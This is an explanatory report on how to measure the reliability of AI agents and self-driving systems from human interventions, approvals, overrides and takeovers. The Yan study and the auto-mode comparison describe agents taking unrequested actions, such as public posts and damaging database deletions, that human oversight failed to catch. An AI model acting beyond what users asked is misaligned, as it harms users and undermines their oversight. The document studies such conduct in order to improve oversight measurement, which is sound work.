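Experienced users' higher interruption rate doesn't show that the agent performs worse for them, because their approval settings also affect how often they interrupt. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, but someone who has approved everything in advance has to interrupt. Suppose all users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't. New users, with 20% of their turns on auto-approval, would interrupt 5% of turns overall. Experienced users, with 40%, would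 interrupt 9%. The settings alone would then produce the whole rise. A gap between 1% and 21% seems unrealistically large, so the settings probably explain only part of the rise.

Longer turns could explain some of the rest. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to rate each user's expertise at the task in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A novice's prompt typically led the agent to take about 5 actions, and an expert's about 12. If users interrupt 5% of five-action turns, and the chance of interruption per action stays the same, they will interrupt nearly 12% of twelve-action turns. The paper measured expertise at the task rather than experience with the agent, but the example shows how much the interruption rate can depend on turn length.

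Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Users who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who didn't give up on the agent earlier, and they may have supervised it differently from the start. Their later sessions will often have used newer models too, so a comparison would have to be designed to separate the effect of experience from that of model version.

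Few of the common reasons users interrupt an agent clearly indicate a fault. The reason most likely to indicate one, supplying missing technical context or a correction, accounted for 32% of interruptions.

An agent can also reduce interruptions by asking questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse, with agents asking questions in only about 3% of turns. If a new version asked more often, interruptions might fall because users would already have given their corrections in their answers.

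Some measures of supervision fall automatically when the agent works for longer. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, from a company that sells software-engineering analytics, defines low supervision as a human being active for at most 30% of a turn. By this definition, supervision was low in 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns and in 9% of turns below the 90th percentile for length. A minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but less than 2% of an hour-long one, so the same amount of attention can count as high or low supervision. The data also can't distinguish a user who interrupts from one who adds information.

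### Differences by expertise

In Anthropic's expertise study, 15% of novice sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28–33% of sessions by users rated intermediate or higher. These figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month, by users in the same broad occupation group. An agent tested mainly by experts would therefore look better than one tested by novices, even on similar tasks.

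When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A session counted as abandoned if it failed without producing any code. Someone who gives up may not refuse or interrupt anything, so novices could have a low intervention rate even if many of their sessions fail.

The study can't show whether experts correct the agent more often, because the model rated users' expertise partly on who corrected whom. A user who caught the agent's mistakes was therefore more likely to be rated an expert.

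### Fewer interventions and more success

Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Over the same period, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This looks like good evidence of a better agent, but at least three explanations are possible:

- **A better model.** It would need fewer corrections and succeed more often. However, the success figure covers only the hardest of four categories of task, while the intervention figure covers all sessions. Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, and a session with fewer complaints from the user may have looked more successful to it.
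- **More trusting users.** Staff who had grown used to the agent may have let more of its choices pass. This could account for the fall in interventions, but it's hard to see how trust alone would double the success rate.
- **Different tasks.** Among Claude Code users in general, Anthropic found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. If such sessions needed ten interventions and all others three, this change alone would lower the average from 5.3 to 4.3.

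Staff may also have learned to give better instructions, which would both reduce interventions and raise the success rate. A better model is probably part of the explanation, but the two averages aren't enough to determine how much of the 39% fall in interventions it accounts for.

The type of task affects how people supervise. For agents that other companies built on its models, Anthropic estimated that a human was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step is impractical when there are hundreds.

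### Approving commands and rejecting plans

By August 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Users seem much more demanding when judged by their decisions on plans than by their responses to permission prompts.

Users refuse plans more often than commands partly because the decisions differ. Most commands are routine, and refusing one stops work that is already under way. A plan is easy to change before work begins, and users may reject a sound one because they prefer another approach. A log's overall refusal rate would be 3.4% if plans made up 1% of its requests and 6.6% if they made up 10%, even if the agent and its users stayed the same.

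Another log might record some of these plan rejections as interruptions. Baumann and colleagues found that presenting a finished plan made up 0.1% of agents' actions but was the last action before 14.7% of interruptions.

Anthropic had earlier reported that users approved 93% of prompts, so refusals fell from 7% to 3%. This could mean that the agent proposes fewer bad commands or that users read less carefully. Changes in users' settings would tend to raise the refusal rate. As of June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that allow certain commands without a prompt. People mostly write such rules for commands they would approve anyway, so a larger share of the remaining prompts should involve doubtful commands.

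Since automated checking became the default on several plans in August, the people who still see prompts have increasingly been those who chose manual approval. They may be more cautious than average, so refusals could rise even if the agent stays the same.

Anthropic's percentages combine all users, so they don't prove that the same individuals are careful in one situation and careless in another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how they reviewed an agent's code and approved its actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

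One careless habit out of seven is a low threshold, and the share for any single type of action was only 21% to 36%. Still, the answers suggest that careful code review is a poor predictor of how someone handles permission prompts. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, so even a thorough code reviewer may miss the damage.

### Identical actions under different permission systems

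In an experiment, everyone can see the same actions, which rarely happens in real use. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. All of them saw the same 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

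Among the 34 people who decided on every action, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved an unrequested public post saying that the user was travelling. Whether the group looks careless or strict therefore depends on which action is used to judge it.

Another 35 people first set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each rule they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything.

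The people with standing rules refused an average of 1.9 unrequested actions each when asked, and the others refused 4.2. The rules automatically blocked another 0.9 per person. The agent followed the same script in both groups, so counting only refusals would make it look more than twice as reliable in the group with rules.

Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, but the group still let more unrequested actions through when the analysis excluded these late recruits. Nobody's real money or data was at stake, so actual users may be more careful.

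### How much developers differ

Wu and colleagues also asked developers to rate, from 1 to 5, how much independence they give their agents in 11 activities, such as testing, planning and documentation. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in these ratings, and differences between activities only 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% includes inconsistent ratings and each developer's preferences about specific activities, such as trusting the agent with tests but not with design.

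The 27.6% comes from general ratings rather than decisions about individual actions, so it is not the between-overseer share for an approval log. Some people may also give top ratings more readily than others on any scale.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more by habit, and the adjustment may not fully remove this effect.

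*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners and found that their permission habits vary just as widely. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default, with some choosing more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. Respondents may be less careful than they reported, since paid testers in a separate experiment approved most of the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted.

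The same person's caution also depends on the situation. In the survey, 77% said they check requests more closely when these involve writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges, and 31% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. An overseer effect measured on hobby projects may therefore not apply to the same developer's work for an employer.

Future agents may adapt to these differences. *Hedwig* (2026) proposes an agent that uses its history with each developer to decide when to check in, after a survey found that developers don't all want the same level of control. This could spare developers many pointless prompts, but it would make their logs harder to compare, because the agent would no longer ask cautious and trusting developers about the same actions.

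### The comparison of flagged sessions

Claude Code's *auto mode* replaces most permission prompts with a check by a second model. Anthropic compared it with manual approval in real sessions from May and June 2026. The comparison covered only sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged for review and that came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data.

A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on. Harm at least this severe that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level.

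These figures show that manual approval does not reliably prevent serious harm. It is unclear from them whether auto mode would have prevented it, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic had advised against relying on auto mode in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed this advice would have kept their most dangerous work in manual mode, which would then look worse because it was used for riskier work.

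Other differences could work in the opposite direction. Auto mode lets the agent work longer without stopping, so its sessions may contain more actions and more chances to do harm. If so, auto mode's advantage per action would be larger than the percentages suggest.

"Manually approved" sessions can also include actions that no person approved, because the rules that let commands run without a prompt still apply in manual mode. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have come from commands the user never saw. That would be a good reason to prefer auto mode, but it wouldn't show that people judge commands badly when they see them.

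Grading only flagged sessions can also obscure which mode has the higher overall rate of harm. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. The percentages would then imply serious unrequested harm in 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones. Auto mode would have the higher overall rate whenever the systems flagged its sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. That might happen if they also flag dangerous attempts that the automated check has already blocked.

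Anthropic's announcement omits the flagging rates and the number of flagged sessions. Chance could easily produce the gap between 6.3% and 2.4% if there were 100 flagged sessions in each mode, but would be a very unlikely explanation if there were 1,000.

If the company randomly assigned users to a mode and graded a random sample of all their sessions, it could learn which mode leads to less harm. The result would still measure the agent and its reviewer together, since harm occurs only when the agent makes a mistake and the reviewer fails to stop it.

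## Assigning overseers so that systems can be compared

Before it starts counting interventions, a company that wants to compare two systems has to decide who will oversee which system. It also has to record enough detail to check afterwards that people followed the plan.

### What to log

| Field | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Overseer identifier | shows whether a few people account for most interventions |
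| Experience with the system, and with this version | separates habit from changes in the software |
| Time since the start of the shift | attention fades during a long watch |
| System version, settings and display | any of them can change what the overseer notices |
| Conditions, such as road, weather, type of patient or type of task | some conditions produce more faults |
| Exposure, including everything the overseer left alone | without it there is no rate |

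Companies are most likely to forget the last field, because software usually writes an entry only when somebody acts. If the log shows only a fleet's total mileage, nobody can work out later how many miles each driver watched, on which version and in what conditions. Overseers' training and instructions belong in the log too, since Gaube and colleagues count knowledge, skills and motivation among the things that make oversight effective.

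Such a log also records each employee's behaviour, so a manager could use it to rank staff by how often they stop the system. People who know this may change their behaviour. Anyone judged by how much work they get through has a reason not to intervene. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore makes it a principle of oversight design that overriding should carry "no career cost under a throughput metric".

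A company can limit the harm by replacing overseers' names with random codes and keeping the key that links codes to names away from line managers. It can record each overseer's experience in broad bands, publish only averages and the share of variation that comes from differences between overseers, and destroy the key when the comparison ends. Each person must keep the same code across systems and versions, or the most useful comparisons become impossible. Codes protect people only partly, because a colleague with the rota can work out who was on duty on a given night.

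### Three arrangements

Suppose overseers' long-run intervention rates have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, as the Boston clinicians' override rates did, and ten people watch system A while ten others watch system B. Each group's average rate has a standard error of 16 / √10, or about 5.1 points. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √(5.1² + 5.1²), or about 7.2 points. Two equally reliable systems would therefore often appear to differ by 7 points or more.

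More decisions per person barely reduce the standard error, as the design effect implies. It is about 7.8 points with 50 decisions each and 7.2 with 500, which is already the minimum. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* works out the same limit for medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment. With five groups per treatment and an intraclass correlation above 0.079, no group size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. The intraclass correlation in Boston was 0.11, and half a standard deviation there is about 25 percentage points, so five clinicians per system could easily miss a 25-point difference. An 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference would take about 40 people per system.

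The 7.2 points don't include any bias from managers deciding who watches what. Drawing lots removes that bias but leaves the standard error unchanged.

In a *crossed design*, every overseer watches both systems, so each person's usual caution cancels out when the systems are compared. *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* (2024) describes the same approach for patients who receive each treatment in turn.

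| Arrangement | Decisions | Standard error of the difference | Bias from who watches what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate overseers, chosen by managers | 20 people × 500 | 7.2 points | possible, size unknown |
| Separate overseers, chosen by lot | 20 people × 500 | 7.2 points | none |
| Crossed, people react alike | 10 people × 1,000 | 0.9 points | none |
| Crossed, reactions vary by 5 points | 10 people × 1,000 | 1.8 points | none |

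In the last row, the gap between A and B varies across overseers with a standard deviation of 5 points. Even then, a design with separate overseers would need about 150 people per system to match this precision.

The earlier example of systems A and B, with 10 and 20 faults per 1,000 decisions, shows what crossing does and doesn't repair. If catch rates and needless-intervention rates stay the same for both systems, each of B's 10 additional faults adds s − a interventions, as before:

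| Interventions per 1,000 decisions | System A | System B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious overseers | 58.5 | 67.0 | 8.5 |
| Trusting overseers | 10.0 | 14.9 | 5.0 |

Both groups' intervention rates now rank the systems correctly, whereas B looked about four times as reliable as A when each system had separate overseers. But a crossed design can show which system is better without showing by how much. B has twice as many faults as A, yet the cautious overseers intervene only 15% more often with it.

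People may also react differently to the two systems. In *Do as AI say*, which gave doctors correct and incorrect diagnostic advice, about 28% of radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong, while another 28% rejected all the wrong advice. If each person saw only a few wrong suggestions, chance would produce some of these extremes. Still, an overseer who accepts every error won't intervene more when a system gets worse. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* found that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicted how AI help affected 140 radiologists, so picking a few "typical" overseers won't solve the problem. It is safer to include more people and measure the difference between systems for each person.

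Many studies include few overseers. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* found a median of six readers (the people who interpret the images) in medical imaging studies, and 69% of the studies had fewer than ten.

The overseers don't all have to see the same cases. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) compared ways of dividing a fixed number of judgements among annotators, and found that differences between systems were detected more often when annotators judged different documents than when they shared them. Shared cases help to measure the overseers, but different cases may be a better use of the same effort if the aim is to compare systems.

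### Order effects and blinding

If every overseer watches the old system first, the measured difference between the systems includes the effects of practice and fatigue. For example, if overseers' intervention rate is 4 points lower in their second week with either system, the new system looks 4 points better than it is. If a randomly chosen half of the overseers start with the new system instead, the drop affects both systems equally and cancels out of the comparison.

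*Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening* used this arrangement. Six readers assessed half the scans with AI and half without, waited a month, and then read the same scans with the two conditions swapped. The wait made readers less likely to remember the scans. In *AI-Assisted Double-Headed Capsule Endoscopy*, everyone read the videos without AI first and with AI afterwards. Shuffling the videos for the second reading made them harder to remember, but any general improvement in the readers between the two readings would look like an effect of the AI.

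Using one system can change how people watch the next, and balancing the order doesn't remove this *carry-over*. Suppose a week with an unreliable system makes overseers wary, raising their intervention rate by 6 points the following week with the reliable one, while the opposite order has no such effect. The reliable system's rate is then 6 points too high in half its record, and 3 points too high on average. A break between systems or discarding the first shifts after a switch may help. The analyst can also use only the data from each person's first system, but that brings back the 7.2 points.

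*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people who supervise a coding agent, shows how short blocks can help. It gave each participant two rounds of three programming tasks, one with no defect, one with an obvious defect and one with a silent defect, in random order. Participants learned how well they had done after each round, which may have made them more careful in the second. Because each round contained all three kinds of task, any extra care could not favour one kind just because it appeared more often in the second round.

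In *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023), Petrick, Chen and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also recommend randomising cases, readers and sessions, and training people before the study starts so that they don't learn to use the tool while it is under test.

Overseers should not know which version they are watching, if this is safe. A driver who knows that the software is new may take over sooner, and a developer who has read that an update is excellent may check less. The company can hide the version number and give the same warnings for both versions. It can then ask overseers to guess which version they had. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding failed, although this may be because they noticed that one version was better.

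The display should stay the same as well. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) notes that doctors' performance with software that marks suspicious areas on a scan may depend on the timing, size, shape and number of the marks. If an update changes both the model and the screen, the comparison can't show which of them changed the intervention rate.

### When experience grows with each update

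Most software updates reach everyone at about the same time. By then, existing users also have more experience, so their records combine the effects of the update and the added experience. Suppose that users start in January with an intervention rate of 30%, that each month of experience lowers a person's rate by 2 percentage points, and that each monthly update lowers it by 1.

| Month and version | Joined in January | Joined in February | Joined in March |
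|---|---|---|---|
| January, version 1 | 30% | | |
| February, version 2 | 27% | 29% | |
| March, version 3 | 24% | 26% | 28% |

The January users' rate falls by 3 points a month, which makes the updates look three times as effective as they are. Adding more users who joined in January would not correct this, because they would all be using version 3 by the time they had two months' experience.

Comparing newcomers with newcomers gives 30%, 29% and 28%, which is the correct drop of 1 point per update. This works only if people who join in March resemble those who joined in January. Early users of a new tool are often enthusiasts, and later ones may use it because their employer told them to.

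Keeping some randomly chosen users on the old version is more reliable. In March, users who joined in January and are still on version 1 would have an intervention rate of 26%, against 24% for those on version 3. Both groups joined at the same time and have the same experience, so the 2-point difference is the effect of the two updates. However, some users go without the improvements, which is hard to defend if an update fixes a dangerous fault.

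In a staggered release, the company randomly divides users into groups and updates one group each week, so that each week it can compare people who have the new version with people still waiting for it. Everyone gets the update eventually, but the comparison covers only the first few weeks, when users are still unfamiliar with the new version, so the log should record their experience with the version as well as with the system.

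Familiarity doesn't always make people defer to a system more. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a study by Stevenson and Doleac of a risk score that Virginia introduced for sentencing. Its recommendations influenced judges less over time. An analyst who assumed that people trust a tool more over time would have corrected for familiarity in the wrong direction.

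### Radiologists with similar patients

Work often reaches people almost at random, even when nobody planned a comparison. For example, a patient who arrives at an emergency department gets whichever radiologist is on duty. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) used this to separate radiologists' skill from their caution in 5.5 million chest X-rays from the US health service for veterans. The study didn't involve AI, but a radiologist deciding whether to diagnose pneumonia faces much the same choice as an overseer deciding whether to intervene.

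A radiologist's *diagnosis rate* is the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia. The *miss rate* is the share of patients who go home undiagnosed and return with pneumonia within ten days. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th raises the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of miss rates to one at the 90th raises the chance of a missed case from 0.2% to 1.8%.

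If radiologists differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more would miss less. Chan and colleagues found the opposite, so skill must differ too. Suppose that two radiologists each see 1,000 similar patients, of whom 60 have pneumonia:

| | Radiologist P | Radiologist Q |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed | 90 | 110 |
| Missed | 5 | 12 |
| Correct diagnoses | 55 | 48 |
| Needless diagnoses | 35 | 62 |

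In practice, only the first two rows are observable, because antibiotics often make it impossible to tell whether a treated patient had pneumonia. But Q is less skilled regardless of the true number of cases. If there were 70 cases instead of 60, Q would still have 7 fewer correct diagnoses and 27 more needless ones.

We can't rank every radiologist this way. A radiologist who diagnosed 80 patients and missed 10 would have 5 fewer correct diagnoses than P but also 5 fewer needless ones. The difference could come from less caution, less skill or both.

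Chan and colleagues assumed a model of how radiologists form and act on a noisy impression of each X-ray. Under this model, skill explains 39% of the variation in decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes. On average, radiologists behaved as if a missed case were 6.7 times as bad as a needless diagnosis. Less skilled radiologists were therefore right to diagnose on weaker evidence, because they were less sure which patients they could safely send home. Similarly, a driver who takes over often may be cautious because they find it hard to judge what the car is about to do. Telling such a driver to intervene less could make the test more dangerous.

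The percentages depend on the model, but the finding that skill differs needs fewer assumptions. The radiologists must receive similar patients, and missed pneumonia must be discovered later at a similar rate for all of them. A company could use the same method if it recorded faults found later in work the overseer had let through.

### Judges who override risk scores

Bail judges in many American courts see a computed risk score and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants recommended for release and released 54% of those recommended for detention.

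A judge may override the algorithm because they see the defendant differently or because they tolerate more or less risk. To remove the effect of risk tolerance, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For example, they would compare a judge who released 80% of defendants with an algorithm that released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who differed from the algorithm's designers only in risk tolerance would then do exactly as well as the algorithm.

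However, the algorithm would release some people whom the judge detained, and nobody knows whether they would have missed court or committed a crime. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. Takeovers pose a similar problem, because once the driver acts, nobody can observe what the car would have done.

When cases are randomly assigned to judges, we can estimate how much misconduct there would be if every defendant were released. Suppose that, among defendants below some risk score, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 14% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 15%. Since the judges receive similar defendants, extending a straight line through these points gives an estimate of 16% for a judge who released everyone. Angelova and colleagues repeated this extrapolation for a range of scores. Without it, they could have concluded only that between 0% and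 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

They use it to estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, and nearly 70% of judges made overrides no better than random ones. An override by most of these judges was therefore poor evidence that the algorithm had made a mistake, and counting overrides would have made the algorithm look worse than it was.

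The result assumes that the extrapolation is sound and that judges care only about misconduct. The law in this city permits no other aim at the bail stage, and the findings were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a more cautious estimate by Rambachan, who used other bail data and assumed less about what judges want. He concluded that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The figures don't conflict, because his is a minimum and making systematic mistakes is a different test from doing worse than an algorithm.

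Angelova and colleagues warn that most of their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify who performs well. An employer with a few hundred decisions per person should be at least as cautious about using such estimates in appraisals.

An experiment needs fewer assumptions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges saw a risk assessment for a random selection of cases. Their decisions matched its recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and 69.9% when they didn't, but the judges made no fewer errors when they saw it.

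The trial could measure the change in errors but not their total number. Suppose each half of the trial contains 1,000 people, of whom an unknown number N would behave well if released without cash bail. Judges release 640 of these N people without cash bail when they don't see the risk assessment, and 650 when they do. The number who needlessly face cash bail is N − 640 in the first case and N − 650 in the second, so the assessment reduces it by 10 whatever N is. Misconduct by people released without cash bail is observable in both halves. The method requires that defendants don't know whether the judge saw the assessment, since knowing might change how they behave.

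The same subtraction would work for comparing two displays, or two ways of training overseers, when the AI system stays the same, but not for comparing two systems with different fault rates, because their numbers of harmless actions would differ.

### Checking that assignment was fair

"Nearly random" usually means random within a certain place and time. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, a core group of judges worked the day shifts, while others covered nights, weekends and holidays. Defendants arrested on a Saturday night may differ from those arrested on a Tuesday morning, so the researchers compared judges within the same kind of shift and period.

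An analyst can check the assignment before looking at any interventions:

1. List what was known about each case before the overseer saw it, such as the road, the weather, the patient's age or the type of task.
2. Within each site and shift, try to predict from this list who got the case. If the prediction works clearly better than chance, somebody or something was matching cases to people.
3. Pay most attention to characteristics that predict faults. An imbalance in the colour of the car matters less than one in rain.
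4. Repeat the comparison using only the sites where assignment looks most balanced.

Chan and colleagues followed this approach. In their full sample, radiologists who diagnosed more had slightly different patients from those who diagnosed less. In a group of hospitals selected for balance on patients' age, these differences were negligible and the main results were similar. This check can't rule out imbalance in characteristics that nobody recorded.

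Balanced assignment is also not enough for every purpose. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a guide for economists, explains how to estimate the effects of decisions by comparing strict and lenient decision-makers. An analyst might use this method to find out whether takeovers prevent crashes. The standard version assumes that a strict person acts in every case where a lenient one would. Differences in skill break this assumption. For the radiologists, Chan and colleagues show that the method would lead to the absurd conclusion that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes patients more likely to return with it. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) tested the method's assumptions on bail data and rejected them in cases of robbery, drug selling and drug possession.

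Comparisons most often fail because companies sensibly assign their most experienced people to the newest or riskiest system and leave the old one with newer staff. If the experienced drivers also intervene more readily, an improved car can look worse than the old one, as happened when the cautious safety driver tested it.

If only experienced drivers watched the new version and only newer drivers watched the old one, statistical adjustment for experience can't reliably correct the comparison. If it's unsafe for newer drivers to test the new version, the company can still randomly assign each experienced driver's shifts between the two versions. The same people then watch both versions, though the result applies only to experienced drivers.

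## Deciding whether each intervention was needed

Even when the same people watch both systems, their needless interventions stay in the count. If a reviewer correctly discarded the cautious overseers' needless interventions afterwards, the counts in the earlier example would fall from 58.5 to 9 per 1,000 decisions for system A and from 67.0 to 18 for system B, which has twice as many faults as A.

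This later review is called *adjudication*. An expert can rate each intervention on a fixed scale, an analyst can sort interventions by what the overseer was trying to do, or a simulator can estimate what the system would have done if left alone.

### Expert review against a fixed scale

In *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) from the Technical University of Munich tested a Volkswagen van running Autoware, an open-source driving system. They made 26 rides on a suburban route over four days in September 2025. The van drove itself for 236 km in a little over six hours, and people intervened 30 times. Five of these interventions came from a remote operator who freed the van when it was stuck.

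An expert then reviewed the recordings and the software's internal data, and assigned each event to one of five levels:

- Critical safety failure: an accident was highly probable without the intervention.
- Precautionary: the van misbehaved for a short time but would probably have recovered.
- Regulatory violation: the van was about to break a traffic rule, with no immediate danger.
- Operational deadlock: the van had stopped safely but could not continue.
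- False positive: the van was driving safely and legally, and the driver intervened out of discomfort or caution.

Six of the 30 interventions (20%) were false positives. Eight happened because the van was stuck, usually behind parked vehicles, and three because it read a red light as green or off. The remaining 13 involved a possible collision or a loss of control, for instance when the van lost track of an object in front of it.

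| Interventions counted | Number | Per 100 km | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 12.7 | 4.8 |
| Without false positives | 24 | 10.2 | 3.8 |
| Also without stuck vans and misread red lights | 13 | 5.5 | 2.1 |

Removing the needless interventions lowers the rate by a fifth. Deciding whether a stuck van counts as a fault makes a bigger difference, so anyone who publishes an adjudicated rate should say which levels it includes. Even the count of 24 may be too high under the definition used here, because a van that would have recovered without breaking any requirement did not commit a fault. With so few events, an observed rate of 10.2 per 100 km is also compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 6.5 to 15.

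A single annotator classified all the events, and Seegert and colleagues acknowledge that the scale is subjective. If a second expert had moved three events into or out of the false-positive group, the rate would have been 8.9 or 11.4 per 100 km instead of 10.2. The annotator used only recorded data, which kept the drivers' explanations from influencing the classification but left out anything the drivers noticed that the sensors did not record.

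Seegert and colleagues attribute the false positives to a lack of trust. Five of the six happened while the van was approaching an object it had detected. But on eight other occasions in the same tests, the van lost track of an object it had detected, and once it began to accelerate towards a bus. A driver who has seen that happen has good reason to brake early, so an intervention can be reasonable even if the data later show that the van was still tracking the object and the intervention wasn't needed.

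### Sorting by the driver's purpose

With thousands of takeovers, it's quicker to ask what the driver was doing than what the car would have done. Wang and Zhou took this approach with ADAS-TO, their dataset of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance. Each takeover comes with a 20-second video and the car's recorded signals. The labels divide the takeovers as follows:

| What the driver was doing | Takeovers |
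|---|---|
| Staying in lane or following another vehicle | 6,329 |
| Turning | 4,192 |
| Stopping for a red light, stop sign or similar | 3,090 |
| Changing lanes | 2,581 |
| Unclear or unusual | 254 |

The final selection reduced the 6,329 to 6,206. More than 60% of the original takeovers were therefore planned manoeuvres or too unclear to use. Treating every takeover as a failure would have given 2.6 times as many failures as the 6,206 that remained. The excess would also have varied with the route, since drivers make more turns in a city than on a motorway.

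Sorting takeovers by purpose doesn't show that the remaining ones were needed. If a nervous driver brakes while the assistance is safely following another car, the takeover stays in the dataset. If a driver changes lanes because the assistance is getting too close to the vehicle ahead, the takeover is excluded, although it may have been a response to a fault. Wang and Zhou wanted to study how people brake, so these errors matter little in their study, but both would matter in a reliability figure. Wang and Zhou also say their data do not show how a conflict would have developed if the assistance had stayed on.

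Even the apparently simple question of what the driver was doing produced disagreement. In a blind relabelling of 325 clips, the new label matched the old one 79.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.53. The formula is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

so the two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement. The team did not record who relabelled which clip. Some reviewers may have rechecked their own work, which would make agreement between different people look better than it was.

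Researchers can also sort interventions by who was responsible. In *Learning from Disengagements*, Hans and Adamy (2025) studied cars in Las Vegas that a human drove remotely, with a safety driver on board. From 14,292 km of driving, they analysed 183 interventions in which the safety driver "appropriately assumed control" after an error by the remote driver. They excluded cases caused by technical failures or other people's mistakes, and used video to classify the rest.

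Interventions fell sharply over the remote drivers' first 400 km, which Hans and Adamy interpret as a learning curve. Safety drivers may also have relaxed as they came to trust a particular remote driver. Reviewing the interventions would not reveal this, because each one that occurred could still be justified.

### Simulating what would have happened

An engineer can also try to replay the situation without the intervention. Waymo published a detailed account of this method in 2020, when almost all of its cars still had a test driver. The aim, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), was to estimate how the car would perform with nobody at the wheel. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe these steps:

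1. Replay the software. The simulator receives the car's position, direction, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, together with the recorded sensor data. It then runs the driving software to find out how the car would have moved over the next few seconds. Waymo used the version that was in the car at the time, because engineers had already used these same takeovers to improve later versions.
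2. Check for overlap. The simulator compares the car's new path with the recorded positions of everyone else. If they never overlap, it predicts no contact.
3. Model the other road users. An overlap may be unrealistic, because other people were reacting to what the test driver did. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the test driver takes over and speeds up again. The driver behind has no reason to brake. In the replay, the car keeps slowing and the recorded vehicle behind appears to run into it. Waymo therefore replaces that vehicle's recorded path with a model of how a person would react, including a reaction time and limits on braking and steering.
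4. Grade the severity. If contact still occurs, analysts estimate the risk of injury from what the car hit, how fast and at what angle.

The data covered 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all from 2019. In more than 99.9% of disengagements, the simulation predicted no contact.

| Expected severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 14 | 16 |
| Possible injury, no airbag deployed | 1 | 8 |
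| Possible injury, airbag deployed in at least one vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

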